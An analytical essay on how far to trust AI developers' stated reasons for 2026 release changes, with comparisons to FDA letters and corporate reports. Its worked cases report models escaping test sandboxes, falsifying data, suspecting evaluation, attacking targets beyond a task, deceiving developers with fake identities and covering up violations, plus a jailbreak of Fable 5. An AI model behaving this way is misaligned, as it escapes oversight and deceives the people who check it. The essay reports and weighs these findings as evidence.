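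The safety flaw alone would have delayed the launch to June 20, but the chip shortage would have delayed it to July 1 with or without the flaw, so the flaw didn't affect the date. If the repair had also taken until July 1, removing either problem alone would not have changed the date. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The usual test of a cause is whether the release would have gone differently without it, and by that test neither problem would have caused the delay, even though the delay obviously had causes.

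The company's statement is true in the sense that it would have waited for the repair anyway. But readers will probably take it to mean that the model would otherwise have come out on June 1, which is false. Asking for "the" reason encourages this mistake. It is better to ask what would have happened without each factor:

| What was enough to delay the launch | Without the safety flaw | Without the chip shortage |
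|---|---|---|
| Only the safety flaw | On time | Delayed |
| Only the chip shortage | Delayed | On time |
| Either one alone | Delayed | Delayed |
| Only the two together | On time | On time |

The last row might describe a release whose date changed because the model had a minor flaw and the company had too few chips for a full launch. The company would have kept the original date if it had faced only one of these problems, so a company that named just one would still be naming a real cause.

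Proving that there was a chip shortage doesn't refute the safety explanation, because the shortage and the safety concern may each have been enough on its own. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that competing explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman sort mixed motives by degree. In their example, presidents who break a promise to protect domestic industry may want to serve voters or to enrich themselves, which gives five hypotheses, running from mainly the first motive, through an equal mixture, to mainly the second. They admit that it is hard to say where "mostly" ends and "predominantly" begins. For a release, the four rows of the table are easier to tell apart, at least in principle, because each implies something different about the launch date.

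Different parts of a release change can have different causes. A chip shortage could explain why a company postponed a model and limited the number of customers, but not why it blocked questions about viruses. A reader should therefore look separately for the cause of the date, the limit on customers and each safeguard.

### Drug companies and their refusal letters

The least certain number in the worked example is 0.70, the chance that a company would cite safety when something else was the cause. The best way to estimate it would be to collect many decisions for which researchers knew both the company's public explanation and the real reason. Nobody has such a collection for AI, but researchers have something close for medicines.

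When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For many years the FDA generally kept these letters secret while an application was pending, though companies were free to publish them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) compares the letters with the companies' press releases, which was possible because the researchers worked at the FDA. It covers all 61 applications that first received such a letter between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided the letters and press releases into separate statements and checked which ones matched.

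| The FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements on whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements on safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Of the 50 press releases they did issue, 13 contained nothing that matched the letter. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (The BMJ, 2015) noted that no company published the letter itself.

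These figures measure how much the companies left out, not how often they said something false. Peter Lurie, who led the study, said that the statements in press releases were "typically accurate" but generally incomplete, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections* (2015). *FDA researchers make case for more transparency*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that only 14 percent of the press statements matched the FDA's. The study had actually found that 14 percent of the FDA's statements appeared in the press releases, and reversing the comparison makes it look as if the companies invented most of what they said. When the FDA published more than 200 letters in July 2025, it cited the same study and said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons. The study is good evidence of omission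 but much weaker evidence of misrepresentation, unless leaving out an important reason counts as misrepresentation.

A company that truthfully named one problem could still leave investors thinking that it was the only one the company had to solve. The letters contained about 11 statements on average, and 48 percent of them cited problems with both safety and efficacy.

Companies disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA can refuse to review an application that is too incomplete. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 such refusals from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in all the letters, about 5 percent, even though the researchers counted a partial mention as disclosure. Companies whose shares trade in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42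 letters, and private companies disclosed one of their 35. Public companies may have disclosed more because they have duties to investors, but the study didn't test this.

In 2024, Daiichi Sankyo, which was developing a cancer drug with Merck, said that the FDA had refused approval because of manufacturing problems and had raised no issues with the safety or efficacy data in the application. After the FDA released its letter to the company in September 2025, Oncology Pipeline's *Real transparency on FDA rejections* found this account technically correct. But in the letter the FDA also noted that a separate trial, meant to confirm that the drug worked, had missed a target set in advance, and recommended a meeting to discuss other trials. The companies later withdrew the application because of that trial's results.

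The letter supported the account that Replimune, another company, had given of the FDA's refusal to approve its drug. Oncology Pipeline cites a report by the news site Stat that Richard Pazdur, the agency's head of oncology, had intervened, not Vinay Prasad, the newly appointed FDA official whom some outsiders had suspected of blocking the drug. The letter confirms what the FDA told Replimune, but it can't show whether the FDA would have approved the drug if Pazdur hadn't intervened. It gives the FDA's stated reasons, and someone could ask whether those were the actual cause, just as this section asks about the reasons AI developers give.

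Outsiders can check future accounts against the FDA's drug rejection letters only if the agency keeps publishing them. It stopped in April 2026 after a drug company filed a petition, and it resumed in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*.

### How companies explain good and bad years

Annual reports are another source of evidence, since managers have to explain why profits rose or fell. In 1983 James Bettman and Barton Weitz studied letters to shareholders and found that companies were more likely to cite outside causes for bad results than for good ones. Chen (2012) found the same pattern in what managers told analysts and investors, and also found that earnings were less lasting at companies whose managers gave themselves more credit.

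A company that blames a recession for low profits may be right, even if the explanation is self-serving. In *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, Gong, Hao and Wang (2024) tried to separate true explanations from excuses in 38,889 annual reports from 1996 to 2019. They searched by computer for phrases such as "due to" near words about the economy or the industry. Then they estimated how much each company would be expected to mention such causes, mainly from how closely its revenue followed the national economy and the rest of its industry. They called the expected part credible and the remainder strategic.

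Both parts grew when a company's performance got worse. By their estimates, a little over three-quarters of the increase was in the strategic part. That doesn't mean three-quarters of the extra explanations were excuses, because their model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between reports. The remainder must include some real outside causes that the model couldn't detect, such as a storm that closed one company's factory.

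Gong and colleagues also found a possible benefit to managers. When strategic explanations increased, chief executives' cash pay depended less on company performance. Investors responded more strongly to earnings when the explanations were credible, but this effect disappeared for companies with a history of strategic explanations.

Kimbrough and Wang (2014), in *Are Seemingly Self-Serving Attributions in Earnings Press Releases Plausible?*, used a random sample of press releases from 1999 to 2005 to examine how investors judge companies' explanations for their earnings. Investors took the explanations into account but did not accept them at face value. Companies that blamed outside causes for disappointing earnings suffered a smaller fall in their share price when more of their competitors also had bad news, and when their earnings usually moved with those of the industry.

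If a developer blames a chip shortage for a change to a release, readers of its system card can check whether competitors also postponed models or limited customers' use. If it blames a dangerous ability, they can check whether outside testers also found it and whether competitors with equally capable models took comparable precautions. A competitor that didn't may have been less careful, so this comparison supports an explanation more easily than it refutes one.

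### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

In the drug studies, the FDA made the decision and explained its objections in a letter to the company, which only had to pass them on. An AI developer usually makes its own decision, and its leaders may not record, or even know, what persuaded them. The closest equivalent in AI is a government order, such as the export-control directive that preceded Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers could compare such an order with the company's account if both were public.

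A drug company gains by playing down safety problems, since they make approval less likely, but an AI developer may gain by emphasising them if it wants to look responsible or avoid admitting that its product was disappointing. The finding that drug companies mentioned only 15 percent of the FDA's safety concerns therefore doesn't imply that AI developers mention too few of their own. System cards are also much longer than press releases, which have room for only a few reasons, but even a system card of hundreds of pages can omit the reason that mattered.

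Annual reports are also a poor match because managers who blame a recession for a loss are denying responsibility for something they didn't want, while developers who cite safety for a delay are taking credit for something they chose. Any self-serving bias should push developers towards reasons that make the choice look prudent, and an outside cause such as a chip shortage might be less flattering.

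Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* that the European Medicines Agency usually publishes an assessment or an explanation even when a company withdraws its drug application. No public body does this for AI models that developers shelve, so researchers can't yet collect the cases they would need to replace the 0.70 in the example with a measured figure.

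## Worked case: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

OpenAI changed its plans for the Astra models four times between July and September 2026. It paused part of their training, postponed the first model's release, limited that model's strongest hacking abilities to a few chosen users, and cancelled its successor. OpenAI explained the first three changes in dated posts and a long system card. Readers have little more than one executive's comments to a newspaper to explain the cancellation.

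### The order of events

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The post doesn't give the start or end date of that pause.

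OpenAI staff described the slowdown at Black Hat, a security conference, in the first week of August. Michael Dalton, a member of the technical staff, said the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

On the night of August 6, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and said it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

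On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said that only a small group would have access to the model's most advanced hacking skills at first. It released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra.

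The Critical finding could have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it, because the slowdown was already under way when OpenAI reached the finding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, dates OpenAI's presentation at Black Hat to August 5, the day before the finding. The hold on the largest training run can't explain the delay to the September release, because OpenAI was using that run to train future versions of Astra.

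### Two accounts of the delay

In the August 7 post, OpenAI gave the Critical threshold as its reason for the stricter measures. It mentioned Hugging Face only to say that Astra had not been involved. Someone who read only this post would think that OpenAI had discovered a dangerous ability and slowed down because its safety framework required it.

On September 1, a spokesperson gave reporters a different emphasis, saying that the release was some weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI had then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*).

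"Everything" was an exaggeration, since OpenAI had written in August that some research had resumed under new controls, and Forlini reported at the time that work on customer products had continued. But OpenAI confirmed in its September post that the pause included "certain training for Astra", so the pause could have delayed the model.

The two accounts seem to describe successive causes rather than competing ones. The incident stopped part of Astra's training for two weeks. Tests then showed that the model might be Critical, a level at which OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. The spokesperson described events in this order, and OpenAI had cited both the incident and the test evidence on August 18.

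The incident and the Critical finding probably each caused part of the delay. The August tests would have triggered the framework's rules even without the incident, and OpenAI would have needed time to build the safeguards. The training pause would still have added up to two weeks if there had been no Critical finding. The two effects are hard to separate because OpenAI had begun isolating and monitoring its research systems after the incident, and Astra needed the same kind of protection. The incident may therefore have caused the pause but shortened the time needed to build the safeguards.

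One of the company's statements fits this account badly. On August 18 it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had imposed strict controls after the incident "to address vulnerabilities that the incident brought to light". Both statements may be true, given the word "specifically". If they conflict, the card is more believable, because a company would rather present its safeguards as planned than as a response to its own failure. The spokesperson's remark in September is believable for the same reason, though it was a minor admission because the incident was already public.

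### A delay without a date

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so nobody outside the company can say how late the model was. Axios described the timing as unclear when OpenAI disclosed its finding in August. On September 1, OpenAI still declined to give a specific time frame, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI had an earlier date in mind. A White House official told Axios in August that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The official knew this only from OpenAI, but the remark shows that, four weeks before the launch, OpenAI was describing the change as a delay.

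A sceptic could still argue that there was hardly any delay. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it announced the finding. It had given METR a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before that model's release, so four weeks between serious testing and launch may be normal. The training pause is evidence against this, since OpenAI can't have planned for it, but only the original schedule would show how much the release was delayed.

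### What the system card adds

In the card's chapter on internal deployment, OpenAI describes the incident, the new controls, the Critical finding and the further controls in the same order. The chapter mentions paused workloads but not a postponed launch or an original date for one.

The card is more informative about why OpenAI went ahead with the release. OpenAI's tests had shown that Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour than that of earlier models. But OpenAI wrote that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and that this made the company "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

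Outside testing only partly supported that argument. Apollo Research, which had three days for testing, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning included the suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that, with so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

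The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the institute could not say how the model would behave outside a simulation.

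OpenAI's evidence for slowing down in August was therefore stronger than its evidence that Astra was ready in September. This leaves open whether OpenAI waited long enough, though it doesn't make the stated reason for the delay less credible.

### Outside evidence and rival motives

The hacking finding is the best-supported part of OpenAI's account. The company first published its framework in 2023, long before it had a model this capable. It used the same definition of Critical on August 7 as in September, so it didn't adjust the threshold after seeing more results. Irregular's tests confirmed that Astra was much better at hacking than Sol. Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, and Sol completed six. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so its results are clearer evidence of a large increase in ability than of a Critical level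 of ability.

These outside results probably came too late to influence the first announcement. On August 7 OpenAI wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test the model. Their findings could have contributed to the designation on September 1, although in that post OpenAI relied on its own tests.

The evidence for the training pause is mostly OpenAI's word. However, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from this step, and estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A company that only wanted a few more weeks to improve Astra would have had no reason to stop training later versions as well.

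OpenAI had other motives for slowing down in public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market flotations, and that several leaders of OpenAI's safety work, including Johannes Heidecke, had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that without a pause, even more researchers would leave. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported that lawmakers in Washington were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

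Freedman still thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had no obvious reason to flatter the company, called the pause a positive sign. The wish to keep researchers is hard to separate from the safety concern, because if researchers threaten to resign over a model's behaviour and executives pause training to keep them, the behaviour is still a cause of the pause.

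*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the Hugging Face incident had begun a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. The remark supports the view that the incident was a cause of the delay, but it comes from one anonymous person and is about AI companies in general rather than OpenAI in particular.

The Critical label may also have helped sales. On release day OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and suggested that it might come to mark the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A warning that a model can break into well-protected systems suits that kind of marketing. But the label also brought weeks of extra work and restrictions that OpenAI expected to annoy customers. The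 company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

### The restriction on hacking skills

OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra to the public but kept its most advanced security functions for a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that these abilities would help defenders fix serious weaknesses but could make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards.

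The restriction closely matches this reason. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with ordinary safeguards completed 2.4 percent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show how an attacker could use a security flaw. With Daybreak Blue it completed 92 percent. For simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. OpenAI had therefore blocked the kind of work its Critical finding was about and left the rest of the model on general sale. A shortage of computing power wouldn't explain such a selective limit.

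The most plausible competing motive is commercial. Forlini reported that OpenAI was relying on defensive cybersecurity as an important source of income and had made selling it a priority for its new head of revenue. Giving approved customers something others can't have might help sell it. That could explain why OpenAI gave defenders access instead of blocking everyone, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI blocked everyone else. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate security work, presumably including work by paying customers.

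### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had intended to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex to handle more complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

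Jain gave fairly specific reasons. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, summarised them as the model being more deceptive than previous models and more likely to exceed the limits of a task. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its own actions.

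Some articles had more dramatic headlines, such as Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), but they relied on the Journal and added no evidence. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) credited the New York Times instead. The Times may have had its own report, but its reporters could have spoken to the same people at OpenAI. Together, the articles therefore provide little more evidence than one self-report.

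Outsiders had almost nothing to check OpenAI's account against. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but said the information released so far didn't show how likely this particular model was to cause harm.

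OpenAI could easily have published the results, because its card for GPT-6 Astra already included tests of both kinds of behaviour. In one, Astra tried to get round a warning or barrier in 19 percent of runs, compared with 64 percent for Sol. Another measured how often a model failed to disclose that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI added an appendix to this card for two smaller models on September 22 and another for a new agent product on September 29, but none for GPT-6.1. A few percentages from the same tests would have shown how much worse the cancelled model was, without helping attackers or competitors much.

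The closest outside evidence is the UK institute's study of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, published on the day of the Journal's report. Jackson quotes the study's finding that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations "at a higher rate" than previous OpenAI models. Among other things, it created fake identities to deceive developers. This makes Jain's account more plausible, because GPT-6 Astra already had a problem with exceeding its authority.

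It also makes the decision harder to understand. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite that weakness and described it as better aligned than its predecessor. If GPT-6.1 was only slightly worse, a small difference in scores separated a worldwide launch from a cancellation. In August, OpenAI had promised to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour. In the September card, it wrote that it would not accept further losses in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model was aligned. Neither promise included a number, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-6.1 crossed a limit OpenAI had set in advance.

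### Doubts about the cancellation

Jackson predicted people would accuse OpenAI of cancelling the launch to excite investors and the public. He replied that many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and that there were signs of investors reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The news also came at an awkward time for OpenAI, the day before its DevDay event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson still criticised OpenAI for repeatedly failing to secure its models, and thought no private company should be making such decisions.

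The accusation of hype is weaker here than it was in August. A model that can hack a browser may appeal to customers, but one that misreports its own work does not, particularly when OpenAI has said it will keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6. A company looking for a flattering excuse would be less likely to choose this one, so Jain's account is stronger evidence of the real reason than a claim that the model was too powerful to release would be.

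Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the news welcome but was sceptical of such announcements in general, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". Newman-Griffis offered no evidence about GPT-6.1 in particular.

A more serious possibility is that the new model wasn't worth releasing. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller GPT-6 models on September 22, so it could skip an October upgrade more easily than usual. Gangwar reported that people expected GPT-6.1 to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and OpenAI's decision to keep the base model suggests that the company saw promise in it. But those expectations don't show how the model performed in tests, and OpenAI would have been reluctant to admit that an upgrade was disappointing.

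### How far to trust each reason

| Release change | Stated reason | Independent support | Strongest rival explanation | Confidence in the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, disclosed in August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra might be Critical | The incident is public, but the evidence for the pause comes from OpenAI | A wish to reassure staff, lawmakers and investors | High for the incident; low for the Critical finding, which came after the slowdown began |
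| Delay of GPT-6 Astra | The pause after the incident, then extra work on safeguards for a Critical model | A White House official knew of the planned delay, and Irregular confirmed a large gain in hacking ability | Four weeks was a normal testing period | Fairly high that both reasons contributed; the length of the delay is unknown |
| Limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills | Attackers could misuse them | Irregular's tests | A wish to sell security tools to approved customers | High |
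| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception and a greater tendency to exceed its authority | None for this model, but the UK institute found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra | The upgrade was too small to release so soon after GPT-6 Astra | Moderate |

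## Worked case: Anthropic's withdrawn, restricted and delayed models in 2026

The evidence on Anthropic's release changes in 2026 is much more varied than the evidence on OpenAI's. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners and published a full system card for it. In June it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after launching them, because of a government order. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays in an essay that also argued for new laws.

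### The June withdrawal

US officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pull its latest model before they used the law. They spent hours trying on June 12, according to one of them in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not detail. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

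Unless Anthropic obtained a licence, the directive barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The lack of such a check helped cause the worldwide shutdown, since Americans could otherwise have kept using the models.

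The order clearly caused the withdrawal. Anthropic kept Fable online through hours of requests and a deadline given by telephone, then disabled it within five hours of receiving the legal order. It said publicly that it disagreed with the order. Anthropic restored access the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, giving outsiders a rare chance to see an effect disappear once its suspected cause was removed.

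### Why the government gave the order

The cause of the order itself is much harder to establish. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern gaining use of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The same day, an official gave another reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

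The next day David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said Amodei had refused a request to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

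The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two more theories. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other is that the order continued an older dispute over the Pentagon's use of Claude. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had already revoked a telecom company's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated.

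Lutnick's letter is the only official document from that day, but it is weak evidence of the motive. Officials who want to use export law have to give a reason that export law recognises, whatever prompted them to act. The letter's scope also doesn't match its stated reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The letter also didn't specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

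The timing favours the jailbreak as the trigger. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If that is right, something changed the government's mind within three days. Anthropic and Sacks both pointed to the jailbreak, and their agreement is more persuasive than either account alone because they were openly blaming each other. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* quotes a person close to the White House as saying that Amazon had told the government about the jailbreak.

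Anthropic later gave a fuller account of what Amazon had found. On June 12 it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one. It said every other model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the order was probably an overreaction, but the jailbreak could still have caused it.

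The government's order probably had at least two causes. A way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain why the government also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around. Concern about who could use Mythos 5 explains that better. Officials also treated the two models differently on June 26, when they let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, an automated filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time.

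The government has not fully explained why it imposed the controls or why it withdrew them. Lutnick said he withdrew them after an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, according to S&P Global (2026).

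OpenAI also came under government pressure that month and confirmed on June 26 that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

### Mythos Preview and its card

No government order accounts for the restriction of Mythos Preview in April, so readers depend more on the company's explanation. In the card's abstract, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities", which could mean several things. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the card, is more specific and says hacking ability drove the decision. The model solved every challenge in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises.

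Another possible concern was what the model might do on its own. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview behaved better than earlier models on nearly every measure, but Anthropic argued that the model's rare lapses could do more damage because it was more capable. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had broken out of test environments and covered up rule violations. But according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, part of the same set of notes, Anthropic started using an early version internally on February 24, six weeks before it published the card. The company was evidently willing to run the model where its own staff could watch it, which suggests that it worried more about what customers would do with the model, although it may also have doubted that customers could supervise the model as well as its staff could.

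Anthropic's choice of partners fits the hacking explanation. It set up a consortium, Project Glasswing, to find and fix weaknesses in existing software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the members include Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic is paying for their access.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Without capacity figures or a witness, this is only a conjecture, though a reasonable one for any large new model. Anthropic did ration Fable 5 when it brought the model back in July. Many subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then needed usage credits.

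The way Anthropic rationed Fable 5 also counts against the conjecture. A company short of computing power can set limits or charge more, as Anthropic did in July, without seeking out the people who maintain critical software and paying for their use. A shortage would explain why Mythos Preview had few users, but not why Anthropic chose these ones. Both factors could still have contributed, and either might have been enough to rule out a general release.

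The changes between April and June are better evidence. In April, Anthropic made general access depend on stronger safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on those safeguards. It then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with hacking tasks blocked. This is what one would expect if hacking risk had held up the general release, although Anthropic could also have gained computing capacity in those two months.

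Capacity figures for April and June would help separate the explanations. If capacity hardly grew and Fable 5 was about as expensive to run as Mythos Preview, a shortage can't have ruled out a general release in April. Both explanations would remain possible if capacity grew several times over. A launch plan from before the hacking tests would be even more useful, especially if Anthropic had set a date for selling Mythos Preview to everyone and then dropped that date.

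### The delays Amodei disclosed in November

Amodei's essay appeared on November 30, and readers can easily confuse the delays it describes. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quote the relevant passages. Anthropic had delayed:

- the general release of some new models, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models required;
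- full internal use of one model, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring;
- the pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

CyberScoop merged these delays, reporting that Anthropic was holding back its latest model for six weeks to develop better safeguards. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also refers to a release, though the article describes a delay in training. The six weeks and the January review apply to training, while Anthropic held back releases because of the weak classifiers. Combining the accounts would wrongly give the length of the training delay as the length of the release delays.

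In the passage about the paused releases, Amodei doesn't name a model, an original launch date or a test result. But the stated reason is plausible, because Anthropic had learned in June that a weakness in its safeguards could take a model off the market.

For the same reason, the government might have contributed to the pause. Anthropic promised in June to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards before broad release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models. Officials may have found the weakness in the classifiers, or Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes more generally that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that aren't obvious. Amodei's explanation would still be true,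 but without government pressure the weak classifiers might not have been enough to stop the launches.

### Was the training delay a real delay?

An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a pretraining delay to Axios on November 24, when asked about employees' fears, so Amodei probably didn't make it up for the essay. He also said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) describes Anthropic's response to an incident earlier in the year.

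A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, wondered whether the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training, in which case the pause would barely disrupt its plans. Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose such a public deception. That is a fair point, but insiders could disagree about whether a gap in the schedule counted as a pause.

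Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay set Anthropic back only if it would otherwise have been pretraining during those weeks. Either the original training schedule or records of how the company used its chips in December would settle this, and METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to ask for both.

Staff transfers are better evidence that Anthropic gave something up. Amodei said the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build models. A gap between training runs wouldn't explain moving staff indefinitely. But these figures also come from Anthropic, and although the transfers show that it was investing in safety, they don't show that pretraining would otherwise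 have begun in November.

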